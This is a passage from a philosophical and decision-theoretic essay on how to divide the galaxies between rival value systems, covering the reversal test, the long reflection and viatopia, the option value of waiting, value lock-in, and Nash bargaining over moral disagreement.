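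Wrongly excluding B could also be hard to correct. Somebody could grant it a share later, but by then A's settlers would hold the galaxies, and the same advantage for defenders would protect them. B's supporters might have died out or lost the wealth and skills needed to build ships. If their books survived, a later generation might read them and adopt B, but it would still need A's settlers to give up territory.

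Both mistakes could therefore be nearly irreversible, in which case their size matters more. In the running example, wrongly including B loses 200 and wrongly excluding it loses 50. Even if nobody could correct a wrongful exclusion, later generations would have to recover three quarters of the loss from a wrongful inclusion to make the two losses equal. But these figures are arbitrary, and wrongly excluding B would be the larger mistake if B did enough good in scenario 2.

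A small share might be easier to correct than either extreme. If B's supporters got one galaxy, the total would fall from 100 to 96 in scenario 1 and rise from 0 to 1 in scenario 2. The gain is tiny, but the galaxy would give B's supporters a place to survive and the means to use a larger share if later generations decided that B was right. Giving them a small share fits what MacAskill calls viatopia, a state of society that can guide itself towards the best outcomes, probably one where many moral views can flourish and many futures remain open. This approach would work only if A's settlers could be made to give up galaxies later and somebody could stop B's supporters from expanding in the meantime.

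### Testing for attachment to the status quo

People may favour a particular share for B simply because it is the current one. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) presents a check for this status quo bias, developed for debates about making people more intelligent. The paper describes a survey in which Californian electricity customers chose among six combinations of price and reliability. Of the customers with a very reliable supply, 60.2 per cent preferred to keep it and 5.7 per cent preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that another group received. Of that group, 58.3 per cent preferred to keep their service and 5.8 per cent preferred the more reliable one.

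The reversal test applies when someone thinks that changing a quantity in one direction would be bad. If they think changing it in the opposite direction would also be bad, they are usually claiming that the quantity is at a local optimum, where a small change either way makes things worse. Most values of a quantity are not local optima, so it would be a coincidence if the current one were, and they should explain why they think it is. There may be a good explanation. For example, switching the United States to metric units might cost more than it was worth. Risk can also be a reason for leaving things alone, but Bostrom and Ord argue that uncertainty favours the status quo only if the expected losses from a change exceed the expected gains.

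The double reversal test takes such costs into account. Suppose a poison in the water supply is about to make everyone slightly less intelligent, and a safe gene therapy can permanently raise intelligence just enough to offset the loss. Using the therapy seems clearly right. Many years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave people more intelligent than they were at the start. Adding more poison to prevent this would be absurd. Bostrom and Ord conclude that the case for using the therapy is strong even if there had never been any poison.

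Suppose B's supporters have 30 of the 100 galaxies, and someone opposes both raising and lowering that number. If p is the probability of scenario 1 and x is the number of galaxies B has, the average value is p(100 − 4x) + (1 − p)x, which equals 100p + (1 − 5p)x. Each extra galaxy for B raises the average if p is below 20 per cent and lowers it if p is above 20 per cent. At 20 per cent, every share gives the same average. Thirty is therefore never better on average than both 29 and 31, so defending it requires a reason other than average value.

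Fairness could be such a reason. Bostrom and Ord accept that equality can create a real local optimum, because moving someone at the average either up or down makes a society less equal. If A and B had the same number of supporters, an equal split could pass the test in the same way.

Complete exclusion also passes the reversal test. B's share cannot fall below zero, so someone who opposes raising it from there can consistently believe that less of B is always better. Someone who wants B to have everything can consistently believe that more is always better. The test is therefore most useful against people who defend an intermediate share.

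The double reversal test has a different weakness here. Suppose a natural hazard cuts B's supporters off from 10 of their 30 galaxies before anyone settles them, and an authority gives them 10 others from a reserve. The hazard later passes, so B's supporters can reach 40. If everyone agreed that they should keep all 40, that would be a reason to have given them 40 in the first place. But A's supporters would want the extra 10 for themselves. The poison example is persuasive because hardly anyone wants more brain damage, whereas the two groups disagree about the value of giving B more galaxies.

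Clarke (2016) argues in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement* that the reversal test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord recognise. Bostrom and Ord also warn that the test is less conclusive for very large changes, and the first division of the cosmos would be an extremely large change.

The status quo before that division is also unclear. Bostrom and Ord describe it as either the current value of the quantity or whatever results if nobody intervenes. Neither A nor B has any galaxies yet, so B's fraction of the galaxies already allocated is 0 divided by 0, which is undefined. What would happen without intervention depends on whose inaction is meant.

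Imaginary starting points still allow a similar check. Someone who wants to exclude B could consider what they would do if the law had already reserved 30 unsettled galaxies for it. Someone who wants B to have 30 could imagine that the law had given it none. In another experiment that Bostrom and Ord describe, people deciding how to invest an inheritance were much more likely to choose an option when told that much of the money was already invested that way. If a person's preferred share for B changes with the imagined law, even though moving the boundary would cost nothing, they are probably attached to the starting point. If their preferred share stays the same, they may still be wrong about B, but status quo bias is less likely to explain their preference.

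## Is putting off the decision the default?

Someone who can't decide whether B should have 30 galaxies or none could leave the cosmos unallocated until people know more. This looks neutral because it doesn't side with A or B, and under joint ownership it would be the legal default, since anyone could veto a division. People who favour waiting usually argue instead that humanity knows too little about what is good and should learn more before doing anything irreversible. None of them compares waiting with including or excluding a particular value system, so the comparisons below are inferences.

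### The long reflection and viatopia

The best-known proposal of this kind is the long reflection. The Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre, defines it as a period of perhaps tens of thousands of years in which civilisation works out what is ultimately of value, possibly before deciding whether to spread to the stars (quoted in MichaelA, 2020, *Quotes about the long reflection*).

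Ord and MacAskill have both promoted the idea of a long reflection. Humanity would first reach "existential security", where the risk of a permanent catastrophe is low and stays low. It would then reflect on what it wants, and only afterwards try to achieve its potential. Suggestions for how long the reflection should last range from centuries to millions of years. The economist Robin Hanson quotes Ord's version at length to criticise it in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea*, a post on Overcoming Bias.

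MacAskill's main reason for delay is that people have often been confident and wrong about morality. Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* discusses an interview in which MacAskill points out that Aristotle defended slavery, despite being extremely clever and devoted to ethics. People today have probably made mistakes just as serious. MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating such questions for 10,000 years, which he considered a trivial delay for a civilisation that might last billions of years.

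He has since made the proposal more general. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) presents viatopia, his name for a society able to guide itself towards the best outcomes, as an intermediate stage. MacAskill compares it to high ground, which lost travellers should climb even if they don't yet know where they are going. Such a society would have things that are useful under almost any set of values, such as scientific knowledge and the ability to avoid war.

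The long reflection is one form viatopia could take. In a 2026 interview with the podcast host Wiblin, MacAskill compared viatopia to the convention that wrote the US Constitution. He would lock in a process of deliberation that allows for experiments but leave the outcome open. Such a society might settle some galaxies while still deliberating, so viatopia does not require people to leave the whole cosmos unallocated.

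### Why waiting can be worth something

Economists have a more exact version of the argument. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental preservation, uncertainty, and irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, also in 1974, studied irreversible environmental decisions. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) restates the idea with a tract of land and two periods. Land developed in the first period stays developed in the second, but an owner who preserves it can still choose in the second period, when they will know which use is worth more.

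Let u(0, θ) be the value of preserved land in the second period and u(1, θ) the value of developed land, where θ stands for whatever is still unknown. An owner who waits and learns θ can pick the better use in every case, so on average they get E[max{u(0, θ), u(1, θ)}]. An owner who has to make the second-period choice in advance gets only max{E[u(0, θ)], E[u(1, θ)]}. The first amount is never smaller than the second, and the difference is the option value of waiting.

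In the running example, suppose that scenarios 1 and 2 are equally likely and that waiting loses one galaxy. Without waiting, excluding B and giving everything to A is worth 50 on average, and an equal split is worth −25. If people waited but learned nothing, excluding B would still be the best choice, now worth 49.5. If they learned which scenario was true, they would give all 99 galaxies to the right value system and get 99. The option value is therefore 49.5, while losing the galaxy reduces the expected value by only 0.5.

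This argument doesn't assume that waiting is doing nothing. It doesn't require extra caution either, since Fisher shows that the result holds even for someone who cares only about averages. Option value can therefore support putting off the decision without any precautionary principle, but the argument needs probabilities, which precautionary principles were meant to make unnecessary.

The OECD describes three conditions for this kind of value: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. The first division of the cosmos clearly involves uncertainty and may well be irreversible. It is harder to say whether waiting would teach people which values are right. Stocker doubts there is a single answer to find. He argues that classical and Christian ideals have proved irreconcilable over two thousand years, even though each contains obviously good values. He also suspects that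 philosophers do their best work in response to the problems of their own time. If so, a long period set aside for thinking might produce less than its supporters hope.

Waiting may not help if the evidence it produces is too weak. Suppose the evidence gathered during a wait points to the true scenario with probability r. B does so much damage in scenario 1 that a decision maker should give B the galaxies only if they are more than 80 per cent confident in scenario 2. If r is 80 per cent or less, the evidence cannot justify that much confidence, so they would give everything to A whatever they found, and the wait would be pointless. If r is 90 per cent, a wait that holds is worth 74.25 on average, compared with 99 for perfect evidence.

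Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher's model also assumes that information arrives whether or not anyone develops the land. But the best evidence about B might come from watching its supporters run a galaxy, which nobody could do while the galaxies stayed empty. People might therefore learn more from a small settlement than from a long wait.

### What a delay costs

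Cosmic expansion is a weak reason to hurry. Ord estimates that about three galaxies become unreachable every year, or thousands of stars a second, but this is only one part in five billion of what people could still reach. Reflecting for 10,000 years would lose about two millionths of the total. A delay of a million years would lose 0.02 per cent, a hundred million years 2 per cent and a billion years 20 per cent.

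In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) rejects "a grand strategy of haste". He thinks a year's delay would be worthwhile if it improved humanity's chance of surviving until launch by one part in five billion, or if it improved what people did with each galaxy by as little.

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) makes the loss from delay sound much larger by counting lives. He assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, contains about 10¹³ stars. If each star could support 10¹⁰ people, the region could hold 10²³ people at a time. Each century of delay would then lose that many possible lives, or more than ten trillion a second. If computers could run human minds, with each star powering 10⁴² operations per second and each mind needing 10¹⁷, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

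Bostrom argues that anyone who wants as many good lives as possible should put preventing existential catastrophe ahead of settling space quickly. Such a catastrophe would wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential, and nearly all the possible good lives would be lost. Delay would lose far fewer, because galaxies last for billions of years and people can realistically change the date of settlement only by years or decades. He calculates that reducing the risk of existential catastrophe by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

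Bostrom's figures assume the lives would be worth living. If B's supporters ran the galaxies in scenario 1, the delay would prevent enormous suffering. His focus on whether settlement ever happens is also too narrow for this problem. MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue in *Beyond existential risk* that the rule of concentrating on existential risk assumes most futures are either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible. They believe people can also influence the long-term future by affecting which values, institutions and distributions of power become locked in.

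The comparison between safety and speed supports waiting only if waiting is safer. In the running example, each extra percentage point of risk that the wait fails lowers the average by almost 2.5, about as much as cosmic expansion would in 125 million years. If waiting made it even slightly more likely that someone would seize the galaxies, that added risk would matter far more than the galaxies lost to expansion.

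Other civilisations could also settle the galaxies first. MacAskill thinks there is about a 50 per cent chance that aliens would eventually settle this part of the cosmos if all life on Earth were destroyed. Ord's figures leave out this possibility, so they may understate how much a very long delay would lose.

### Why waiting takes work

Somebody has to police a wait and stop early settlers, who have good reasons to go. Stocker notes that the first group to explore the galaxy might gain so much that breaking the wait would be rational from a selfish point of view. The more people expect someone else to break the wait, the less they gain by keeping to it, and the more likely they are to break it themselves.

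Stocker concludes that only authoritarian institutions could maintain such a wait. But creating a new world order is the kind of decision that the long reflection is supposed to examine first. He thinks the same problem arises earlier, since removing the danger of nuclear war might require a global government or a single dominant power. According to the EA Forum's *Long reflection*, making humanity safe enough to reflect would almost certainly involve large, irreversible decisions about government, space settlement and changes to the human mind.

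Hanson goes further and argues that irreversible change is normal. Within a few decades, millions of small choices together have often changed society so deeply that the change would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing this for centuries would take much stronger and more intrusive coordination than preventing a nuclear war or a pandemic, and Hanson thinks such coordination should be called "world government".

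He also expects a long wait to change the people living through it. They would grow used to a static world of debate, and many would come to think it ideal. If ending the wait required a strong consensus, a small group could block every proposal, and the wait might last forever.

Ord had already tried to avoid a world government, warning in passages Hanson quotes that a single centre of power could lead to global totalitarianism or lock in bad values. He guesses that existential security would need only "the bare minimum" of binding international constraints. This is a reasonable answer on preventing catastrophes, but Hanson mainly objects to the next stage, when people would have to avoid every action that might lock in part of the future.

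The forum post *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* says that a long reflection would be rather dystopian but argues that the alternatives are worse, including an AI that destroys humanity and an economy of copied and edited minds whose values drift under competitive pressure. It acknowledges that the wait could last forever, but argues that even this would be better. This is a fair reply to anyone who rejects the long reflection without considering the alternatives. It does not answer the objection that the wait is impossible, because an unstable wait could lead to the same disasters.

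A wait that applied only to distant galaxies would escape much of Hanson's criticism. People could change their governments, technology and way of life as much as they liked, as long as nobody launched a probe. Hanson accepts that people might slow change in a few limited areas for a limited time. But life on Earth would keep changing during the wait, and some of those changes could determine in advance who would get the galaxies.

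### How values can lock in during a wait

Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* describes several ways this could happen, most of them involving artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the mental work people do. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-In* that AGI could make extreme kinds of lock-in technically possible for the first time.

MacAskill illustrates their reasoning with the example of a dominant world power that wants to preserve its constitution. The power trains an AGI that understands the constitution and has the goal of enforcing it. It then puts the AGI in charge of the police and the army, or makes sure that every military and police robot obeys the constitution. It keeps copies of the AGI in many places to protect it from destruction. If later versions seem to have drifted, the original can check them, as though Americans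 could ask James Madison what he meant. Two rival countries could use the same method to enforce a treaty, including one that kept the galaxies unallocated.

Individual rulers could also last much longer. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with the copies. Even without a dictator, parents and companies might design new minds that shared their values, and people might alter their own brains so they could never doubt their religion or party.

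These technologies could undermine the learning that makes waiting valuable. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science often advances because older scientists die and younger ones replace them. MacAskill thinks moral progress may work similarly. If so, people who never died, or whose children could not disagree with them, might debate for 10,000 years without changing anyone's mind.

Who governed during the wait would matter for the same reason. In the interview with Wiblin, MacAskill says a single ruler would be less likely to reflect well, and would probably have the wrong moral views even after reflecting. People tend to improve their views by arguing with others they can't ignore. So if the wait depended on one very powerful enforcer, it could last a long time and people might still learn very little.

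Lock-in can happen without a deliberate plan to last forever. MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which leaders who are secure for 10 years use that time to secure themselves for another 20, and then another 40. If the terms kept doubling, ten of them would cover more than 10,000 years. He expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the future will be, mostly through causes other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

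Suppose A's values become locked in during a wait. Nobody has allocated the galaxies or formally excluded B, but everyone with a say in the decision now supports A and always will. A eventually gets 99 galaxies, which are worth 99 in scenario 1 and 0 in scenario 2. The average of 49.5 is slightly less than the average from excluding B at the start, because the wait has also excluded B but left one galaxy fewer. If B's values became locked in instead, the average would be −99.

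### Which value systems can afford to wait?

How much is lost by delaying depends on one's values. A total utilitarian, who wants as much well-being as possible no matter when it occurs or who enjoys it, loses only about one part in five billion for each year of delay. Bostrom contrasts this with a person-affecting view, on which people's main duties are to those who exist now and those who will exist anyway. On that view, an empty galaxy is no loss to people who would never have been born, but people alive now who die before the galaxies become available lose any chance of benefiting from them.

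He first supposes that nobody alive today will live to use the wider universe. A person-affecting utilitarian would then want to prevent human extinction mainly because extinction would cut about 40 years from the average life. That loss would be terrible but comparable to the losses from poverty and disease, and the galaxies would hardly matter.

Bostrom thinks people should assign a probability of at least 1 per cent to some of those now alive surviving long enough to benefit from advanced technology. Medicine might halt ageing, for example, and people might then live for billions of subjective years with much greater mental powers. Even a small chance of this could be enormously valuable, unless extra resources soon stopped making people much better off. A person-affecting utilitarian would therefore want technology to advance quickly, before people now alive die of old age, but would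 have to balance this against the risk of a catastrophe. A total utilitarian, by contrast, should always choose safety over speed.

A total utilitarian would thus lose almost nothing by waiting 10,000 years, while someone who cares only about present people might lose everything at stake. For the second person, a long deferral has the same effect as exclusion. People who discount the future would also lose. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, a galaxy received after a century is worth about 37 per cent as much as one received now.

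Stocker makes a related complaint on behalf of everyone who would have to live through the long reflection. Five hundred generations would give up benefits for people even more distant from them than the builders of the pyramids are from us. Longer lives might solve this problem, because the people who sacrificed could then enjoy the result, but Stocker adds that whether to extend human life so far is another question people were supposed to consider during the long reflection.

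People who lose by waiting could be compensated. If extra wealth adds little to an already very comfortable life, present people might be satisfied with a larger share of the solar system's resources and leave the galaxies for later. This would not help someone who hoped to live for billions of years and needed a galaxy's energy to do it. Compensation might make deferral fairer, but the need for it shows that waiting favours patient value systems.

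### How likely must a wait be to hold?

The choice between excluding B now and waiting depends heavily on the chance that the wait fails, q. A wait that holds and reveals the truth is worth 99. If the wait fails and the wrong side seizes the galaxies, the result is −297 in scenario 1 and 0 in scenario 2. With even odds on the two scenarios, a failed wait is therefore worth −148.5 on average. The average value of deferral is

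99(1 − q) − 148.5q = 99 − 247.5q.

Excluding B is worth 50, so deferral has the higher average only if 247.5q is below 49, so q must be below about 20 per cent. If q is 5 per cent, deferral is worth about 87 and is clearly better. If q is 30 per cent, deferral is worth about 25, and excluding B is better.

The threshold changes with the assumptions. The table varies them one at a time, and its first row repeats the result above.

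| Assumptions | Value if the wait holds | Value if it fails | Value of excluding B now | Highest q at which waiting is as good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even odds, and the wrong side seizes the galaxies | 99 | −148.5 | 50 | 19.8% |
| Either side is equally likely to seize them | 99 | −24.75 | 50 | 39.6% |
| A's values lock in during a fifth of the waits that hold | 89.1 | −148.5 | 50 | 16.5% |
| The evidence from a wait is 90 per cent reliable | 74.25 | −148.5 | 50 | 10.9% |
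| Scenario 1 is 90 per cent likely | 99 | −267.3 | 90 | 2.5% |

In the last row, the decision maker already has a good idea of the answer and so has little to gain by waiting. Excluding B is worth 90, and perfect information could add at most 10. In the second row, a failed wait does less harm because the right side sometimes wins the scramble, so the decision maker can accept a higher risk of failure.

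A long wait also has more time to fail. If the chance of failure is the same every year, keeping the total risk below 20 per cent requires an annual chance below about one in 450 for a wait of a century, and below about one in 45,000 for a wait of 10,000 years. By Ord's figures, cosmic expansion would hardly affect the comparison over either period. The strongest reason to keep a wait short is that the people enforcing it may fail.

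Nobody has a reliable estimate of q. Hanson and Stocker would presumably put it very high for any wait lasting thousands of years, and a supporter of the long reflection would have to put it much lower. They disagree about politics and technology, and calling deferral the default would not resolve that. If deferral were the default, everyone would wait unless somebody proved that the wait would collapse, even though the danger might be real.

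### Temporary and partial allocations

Supporters of deferral could ask for a very short pause and then renew it, as Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* suggests, rather than ask for thousands of years at once. The leading country in AI might stop frontier development for a month, realise it needed more time, and extend the pause by another month and then by several. MacAskill considers this much more feasible than agreeing on a long pause at the start. People would also decide on each extension with better information and, he hopes, better advice from AI.

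He applies the same idea to space. Once human-level AI exists and does what people intend, the leading country could invite every other country to a constitutional convention. The delegates would have a month to write rules for the new world, including how to allocate space resources. If they needed longer, they could adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then renegotiate it. Deliberation could end within months or last for thousands of years, depending on how long people found they needed.

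This answers part of Hanson's criticism, because nobody has to create a static world government in advance. But renewable pauses work the same way as lock-in escape velocity, as MacAskill acknowledges when he calls them a positive version of it. A government that could renew its emergency powers every year might use each year to make the next renewal easier.

People could also allocate some of the galaxies now and leave the rest for later. Suppose an authority permanently gives A and B ten galaxies each and defers the other 80. A's ten would be worth 10 in scenario 1 and 0 in scenario 2, while B's would be worth −30 and 10. Averaged over the two scenarios, the 20 galaxies are worth −5 in total. If the delay again loses 1 per cent of the deferred galaxies, 79.2 remain, and the plan is worth 74.2 − 198q.

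At any given q below about 50 per cent, this is worse than deferring everything. But the plan might lower q, because groups that already have some galaxies have less reason to start a fight and more to lose in one. If the plan reduced the chance of failure from 30 to 10 per cent, it would be worth about 54, compared with 25 for full deferral and 50 for excluding B. It would also let people observe how each group behaved. However, B's supporters might use their ten galaxies as a base for seizing the others, which would raise q and make the plan worse still.

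Leases could avoid permanent mistakes if the galaxies returned to common control when the leases ended. This might work near the Earth. But a notice to leave would take millions of years to reach the Andromeda galaxy, and the tenants could ignore it if star systems are as easy to defend as MacAskill suggests. Without an enforcer who travelled with the first settlers, a lease there would amount to permanent ownership.

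Any temporary arrangement also needs a rule for what happens if people can't agree on the next one. If the ban on settlement lapses with the temporary constitution, the groups with the fastest ships will gain by blocking a renewal. If the ban continues until everyone agrees to replace it, a small group could keep the galaxies empty forever, as Hanson feared. The delegates would have to choose between these rules before the first year began.

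## Can bargaining between value systems supply a baseline?

When delegates choose a rule for what happens if their talks fail, they are choosing what bargaining theorists call a disagreement point, which is what each party gets without an agreement. This might serve as a baseline for the galaxies. A's and B's supporters would only have to agree on a division that both preferred to no deal, even if they still disagreed about which value system is right. Philosophers have used bargaining theory to study moral disagreement, but no known source uses it to find a baseline for dividing the cosmos, so the galaxy calculations below are inferences.

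### The Nash bargaining solution

The mathematician John Nash published the standard theory in 1950. It gives each party a utility function, a numerical scale of how much that party values each outcome. Let u₁ and u₂ be the parties' utilities from a proposed deal, and d₁ and d₂ their utilities at the disagreement point. The Nash bargaining solution is the deal that makes the product

(u₁ − d₁) × (u₂ − d₂)

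as large as possible, counting only deals that leave neither party worse off than no deal.

Multiplying the gains favours deals that share them evenly. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, compare a deal in which each party gains 4 with one in which they gain 2 and 6. The gains add up to 8 in both deals, but their product is 16 in the even deal and 12 in the uneven one.

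Nash proved that only this rule meets four conditions. Changing the units of a party's scale must make no difference. No other available deal can be better for one party without being worse for the other. Parties in identical positions must do equally well. Removing a deal the parties would not have chosen must not change the result.

Suppose each group cares only about how many galaxies it gets and values every galaxy equally. If A's supporters get x of the 100 galaxies, B's get 100 − x, and the product is largest when

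x = 50 + (d₁ − d₂)/2.

| What happens without a deal | d₁ (A) | d₂ (B) | A's galaxies | B's galaxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cosmos stays empty | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| A's supporters can claim 40 galaxies and B's none | 40 | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| A's supporters carry out a threat against B's | 0 | −50 | 75 | 25 |
| Exclusion: A gets everything | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Inclusion: an equal split | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
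| Deferral fails, and A's side has a 70 per cent chance of seizing 99 | 69.3 | 29.7 | 69.8 | 30.2 |

In the second row, A's supporters keep the 40 galaxies they could have claimed without a bargain, and the two groups share the other 60 equally. In the third, A's supporters could claim nothing on their own, but they can do something that B's supporters consider as bad as gaining 50 galaxies would be good. Being able to do this gets A's supporters more than being able to claim 40 galaxies would.

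Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) explain in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* that the disagreement point affects the result in two ways. It rules out any deal that leaves a party worse off than it would be at that point. It also strengthens the position of a party with little to gain from a deal, because that party can more easily walk away.

A version with unequal weights raises the two gains to the powers p and 1 − p before multiplying them. A's supporters then get their disagreement utility plus a fraction p of what is left to share, so x = d₁ + p(100 − d₁ − d₂). If the cosmos stays empty without a deal and A has a weight of 75 per cent, A's supporters get 75 galaxies, the same number they got from the threat with equal weights.

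### What exclusion, inclusion and deferral imply

Under both exclusion and inclusion, every galaxy is already allocated, so nothing is left to share. If either is the disagreement point, the bargainers end up with that same allocation. The earlier rule against falling 50 or more below a baseline had the same defect.

Deferral is harder to assess as a baseline because its value depends on how people expect the wait to end. If both groups expect it never to end, waiting leaves them with nothing, so they split the galaxies equally. If they expect somebody to break it, the likely winner of the resulting scramble gets most of the galaxies. Each group may also expect the wait to prove it right. If each is 90 per cent sure of eventually getting 99 galaxies, each expects about 89 from waiting, and no division of 100 galaxies can satisfy both. Groups this confident could therefore block every deal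 while sincerely supporting open-minded reflection.

So far each group has cared only about its own galaxies. Suppose A's supporters instead judge outcomes by the values in scenario 1, where a galaxy is worth +1 under A and −3 under B. They would rather leave the cosmos empty than accept fewer than 75 galaxies, because 25 galaxies under B would cancel out 75 under A. If an empty cosmos is the disagreement point, the two groups share the remaining 25 equally, and A's supporters get 87.5. If they valued a galaxy under B at −9, they would get 95. The more a group dislikes its rival's values, the less it loses by refusing a deal, so bargainers would have a reason to exaggerate their dislike.

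A deal that pleases both groups could still be a disaster. An equal split is worth −100 in scenario 1, and the people who would suffer in B's galaxies have no say in the bargaining.

### Moral theories as bargainers

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use bargaining to help one person who is unsure which moral theory is true. They treat each theory as a party, weighted by the person's credence, or degree of belief, in it. Splitting a theory into two identical copies makes no difference, because the copies' weights add up to the original's. But at a real convention that gave each delegation equal weight, A's share would fall from a half to a third if B's supporters split into two sects.

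Theories don't negotiate, so there is no obvious fact about what would happen if they failed to agree, which is called the disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that it is unclear how to identify this point, and that the task is to choose one that gives satisfactory advice. They consider three kinds of candidate. The first gives each theory the worst available result by its own standards. The second, the "random dictator", is a lottery that selects one theory to settle every choice, with each theory's chance equal to the decision-maker's credence in it. The third comes from outside the bargaining problem, such as doing nothing.

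If A and B have equal credence and a galaxy under B is again worth −3 by A's standards, these candidates do not all give the same split. The worst result by A's standards is B getting everything, which is worth −300, and the worst by B's standards is B getting nothing. Bargaining from these worst results gives an equal split, as does bargaining from the random dictator. But if the starting point is doing nothing, and that means leaving the cosmos empty, A gets 87.5 galaxies.

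The worst-result candidate has a further problem, which Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate with a grant-maker called Abdullah. He is undecided between two forms of utilitarianism, the first counting all sentient creatures and the second only humans. Cash transfers to poor people score 10 on both theories. Leaflets promoting veganism score 20 on the first and 0 on the second, while eradicating a local disease scores 15 and 9. A fourth applicant wants to inject rats with randomly chosen chemicals, which scores −50 and 0.

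Nobody would fund the rat experiments, so they should not affect the decision. But when Abdullah has equal credence in the two theories, their scores imply that he should choose disease eradication if the experiments are not an option and cash transfers if they are. The choice changes because the experiments lower the worst result on the first theory from 10 to −50. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest avoiding this by ignoring any option that another option beats on one theory and at least equals on the other.

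The danger would be greater with galaxies. Suppose someone proposed a plan worth −600 by A's standards and 0 by B's. Including that plan in the calculation would cut A's share from 50 galaxies to 12.5, even if nobody wanted it.

A bad enough disagreement point can also overwhelm the weights. Suppose each theory again values only its own galaxies, and B has just 1 per cent of the credence. B gets one galaxy if both disagreement points are 0, but all 100 if A's is −9,900. Bargaining is not immune to "fanaticism", where a theory with tiny credence but enormous stakes determines the decision, though Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find it somewhat more resistant than its main rival.

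### One negotiation or several?

The result also depends on which issues are negotiated together. In another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, Jenny must either kill one person or let two die, and must give a budget either to homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism, under which the budget matters more, and common-sense morality, under which the killing matters more. If she settles the issues separately, the Nash solution is to toss a coin for each, which scores 0 on average under both theories. If she settles them together, she can refuse to kill and give the money to reducing extinction risk, which scores 9 under both.

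A convention might likewise divide the Earth and the distant galaxies differently if it negotiated over them together rather than separately. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt consider this a serious problem, because bargaining over anything less than every decision at once seems arbitrary. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that people should bargain over whatever plans they can decide on now. Jenny can easily decide both of her questions together, but it is less clear what a convention could decide about galaxies its ships would not reach for millions of years.

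Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's other main worry is that the Nash solution can score a compromise and a gamble equally. When value rises in proportion to spending, splitting a charity budget equally between two causes gives each theory the same average score as tossing a coin for the whole budget. Similarly, giving each side 50 galaxies would be no better than tossing a coin for all 100. In scenario 1, both have an average value of −100, but the split yields −100 for certain, while the coin toss might yield −300. A cautious person would probably care about that difference.

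The main rival to bargaining is to maximise expected choiceworthiness. This method scores each option by every theory, multiplies each score by the person's credence in that theory, and adds up the results. It requires a way to compare scores across theories, which bargaining does not. In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred at least one version of this method to bargaining. The published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), calls the comparison between the two an open question.

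### Starting from a proportional share

Kaczmarek and colleagues choose a different disagreement point. Their "Moral Marketplace Theory" builds on an idea in Plant (2022), *Wheeling and dealing*. It gives an imaginary representative of each theory a share of a person's resources in proportion to the person's credence in that theory. If the representatives make no deal, each spends its share as its theory recommends. Someone with 80 per cent credence in A and 20 per cent in B would therefore start from 80 galaxies for A and 20 for B.

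One of their examples shows why the representatives might then trade. Jane, who is giving away her savings, has equal credence in total utilitarianism and in anti-natalism, which holds that creating people is gravely wrong. Without a trade, one representative would fund fertility treatment and the other contraception, and the effects would cancel out. Both also value malaria nets, though less than their favourite causes. If each representative scores its own favourite cause 10, the other's favourite −10 and malaria nets 3, splitting the money equally between the two favourites scores 0 for both. Spending it all on nets scores 3 for both, and this is the Nash solution.

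Kaczmarek and colleagues defend their disagreement point by comparing it with a market, where people trade things they already own. They also find it intuitive to split donations in proportion to credence, and point out that some large donors seem to do so. In their view, this makes their choice principled, whereas Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave their disagreement point to be adjusted until the theory gives good advice.

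This defence is reasonable for Jane, because nobody else has a claim to her savings. It is much weaker for the galaxies, where initial ownership is part of the dispute. Two decision makers with different credences would also start from different shares. For example, if A's supporters were certain of A and B's were certain of B, each group would give itself all 100 galaxies.

Proportional shares also work poorly for decisions that can't be divided, such as which single code the nightwatchmen should enforce. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest instead giving each representative a lottery ticket, with a chance of winning equal to the credence in the view it represents. The representatives may then make a deal before the draw. If they can't agree on a deal, the person could either hold the lottery or choose the option most likely to win. The three co-authors disagree about whether real randomisation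 is plausible when one option is to push a man in front of a trolley.

### Should threats count?

Two theories of the social contract disagree about where bargaining between real people should begin. In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), the economist James Buchanan started from where people actually are. Without law, they would spend much of their effort stealing from each other and defending themselves, until they settled into a stable distribution of goods. They could then agree to disarm and save the effort they had put into fighting, but the strong would keep their advantage. If a scramble for the galaxies would leave A's supporters with 60 and B's with 20, and destroy the remaining 20, this approach combined with Nash's rule would give them 70 and 30.

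The philosopher David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that nobody has a good reason to honour a deal produced by coercion. He imagined slaves who agree to go on serving their masters if the masters give up force. Once the masters did, the former slaves would have no reason to continue serving them. Gauthier therefore required the starting point for bargaining to respect a version of Locke's proviso, which forbids a person from improving their own position by making others worse off than they would be if that person were absent. He made an exception for people who would otherwise become worse off themselves.

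Gauthier's proviso would exclude the threat in the third row of the table. B's supporters would not face it if A's supporters did not exist, so their starting point should be 0 instead of −50, and the division returns to 50 each. But the proviso doesn't settle who may claim which galaxies. Each group could take all 100 if the other did not exist, so no division can give both groups what they would have had alone, and Gauthier's exception applies to both equally.

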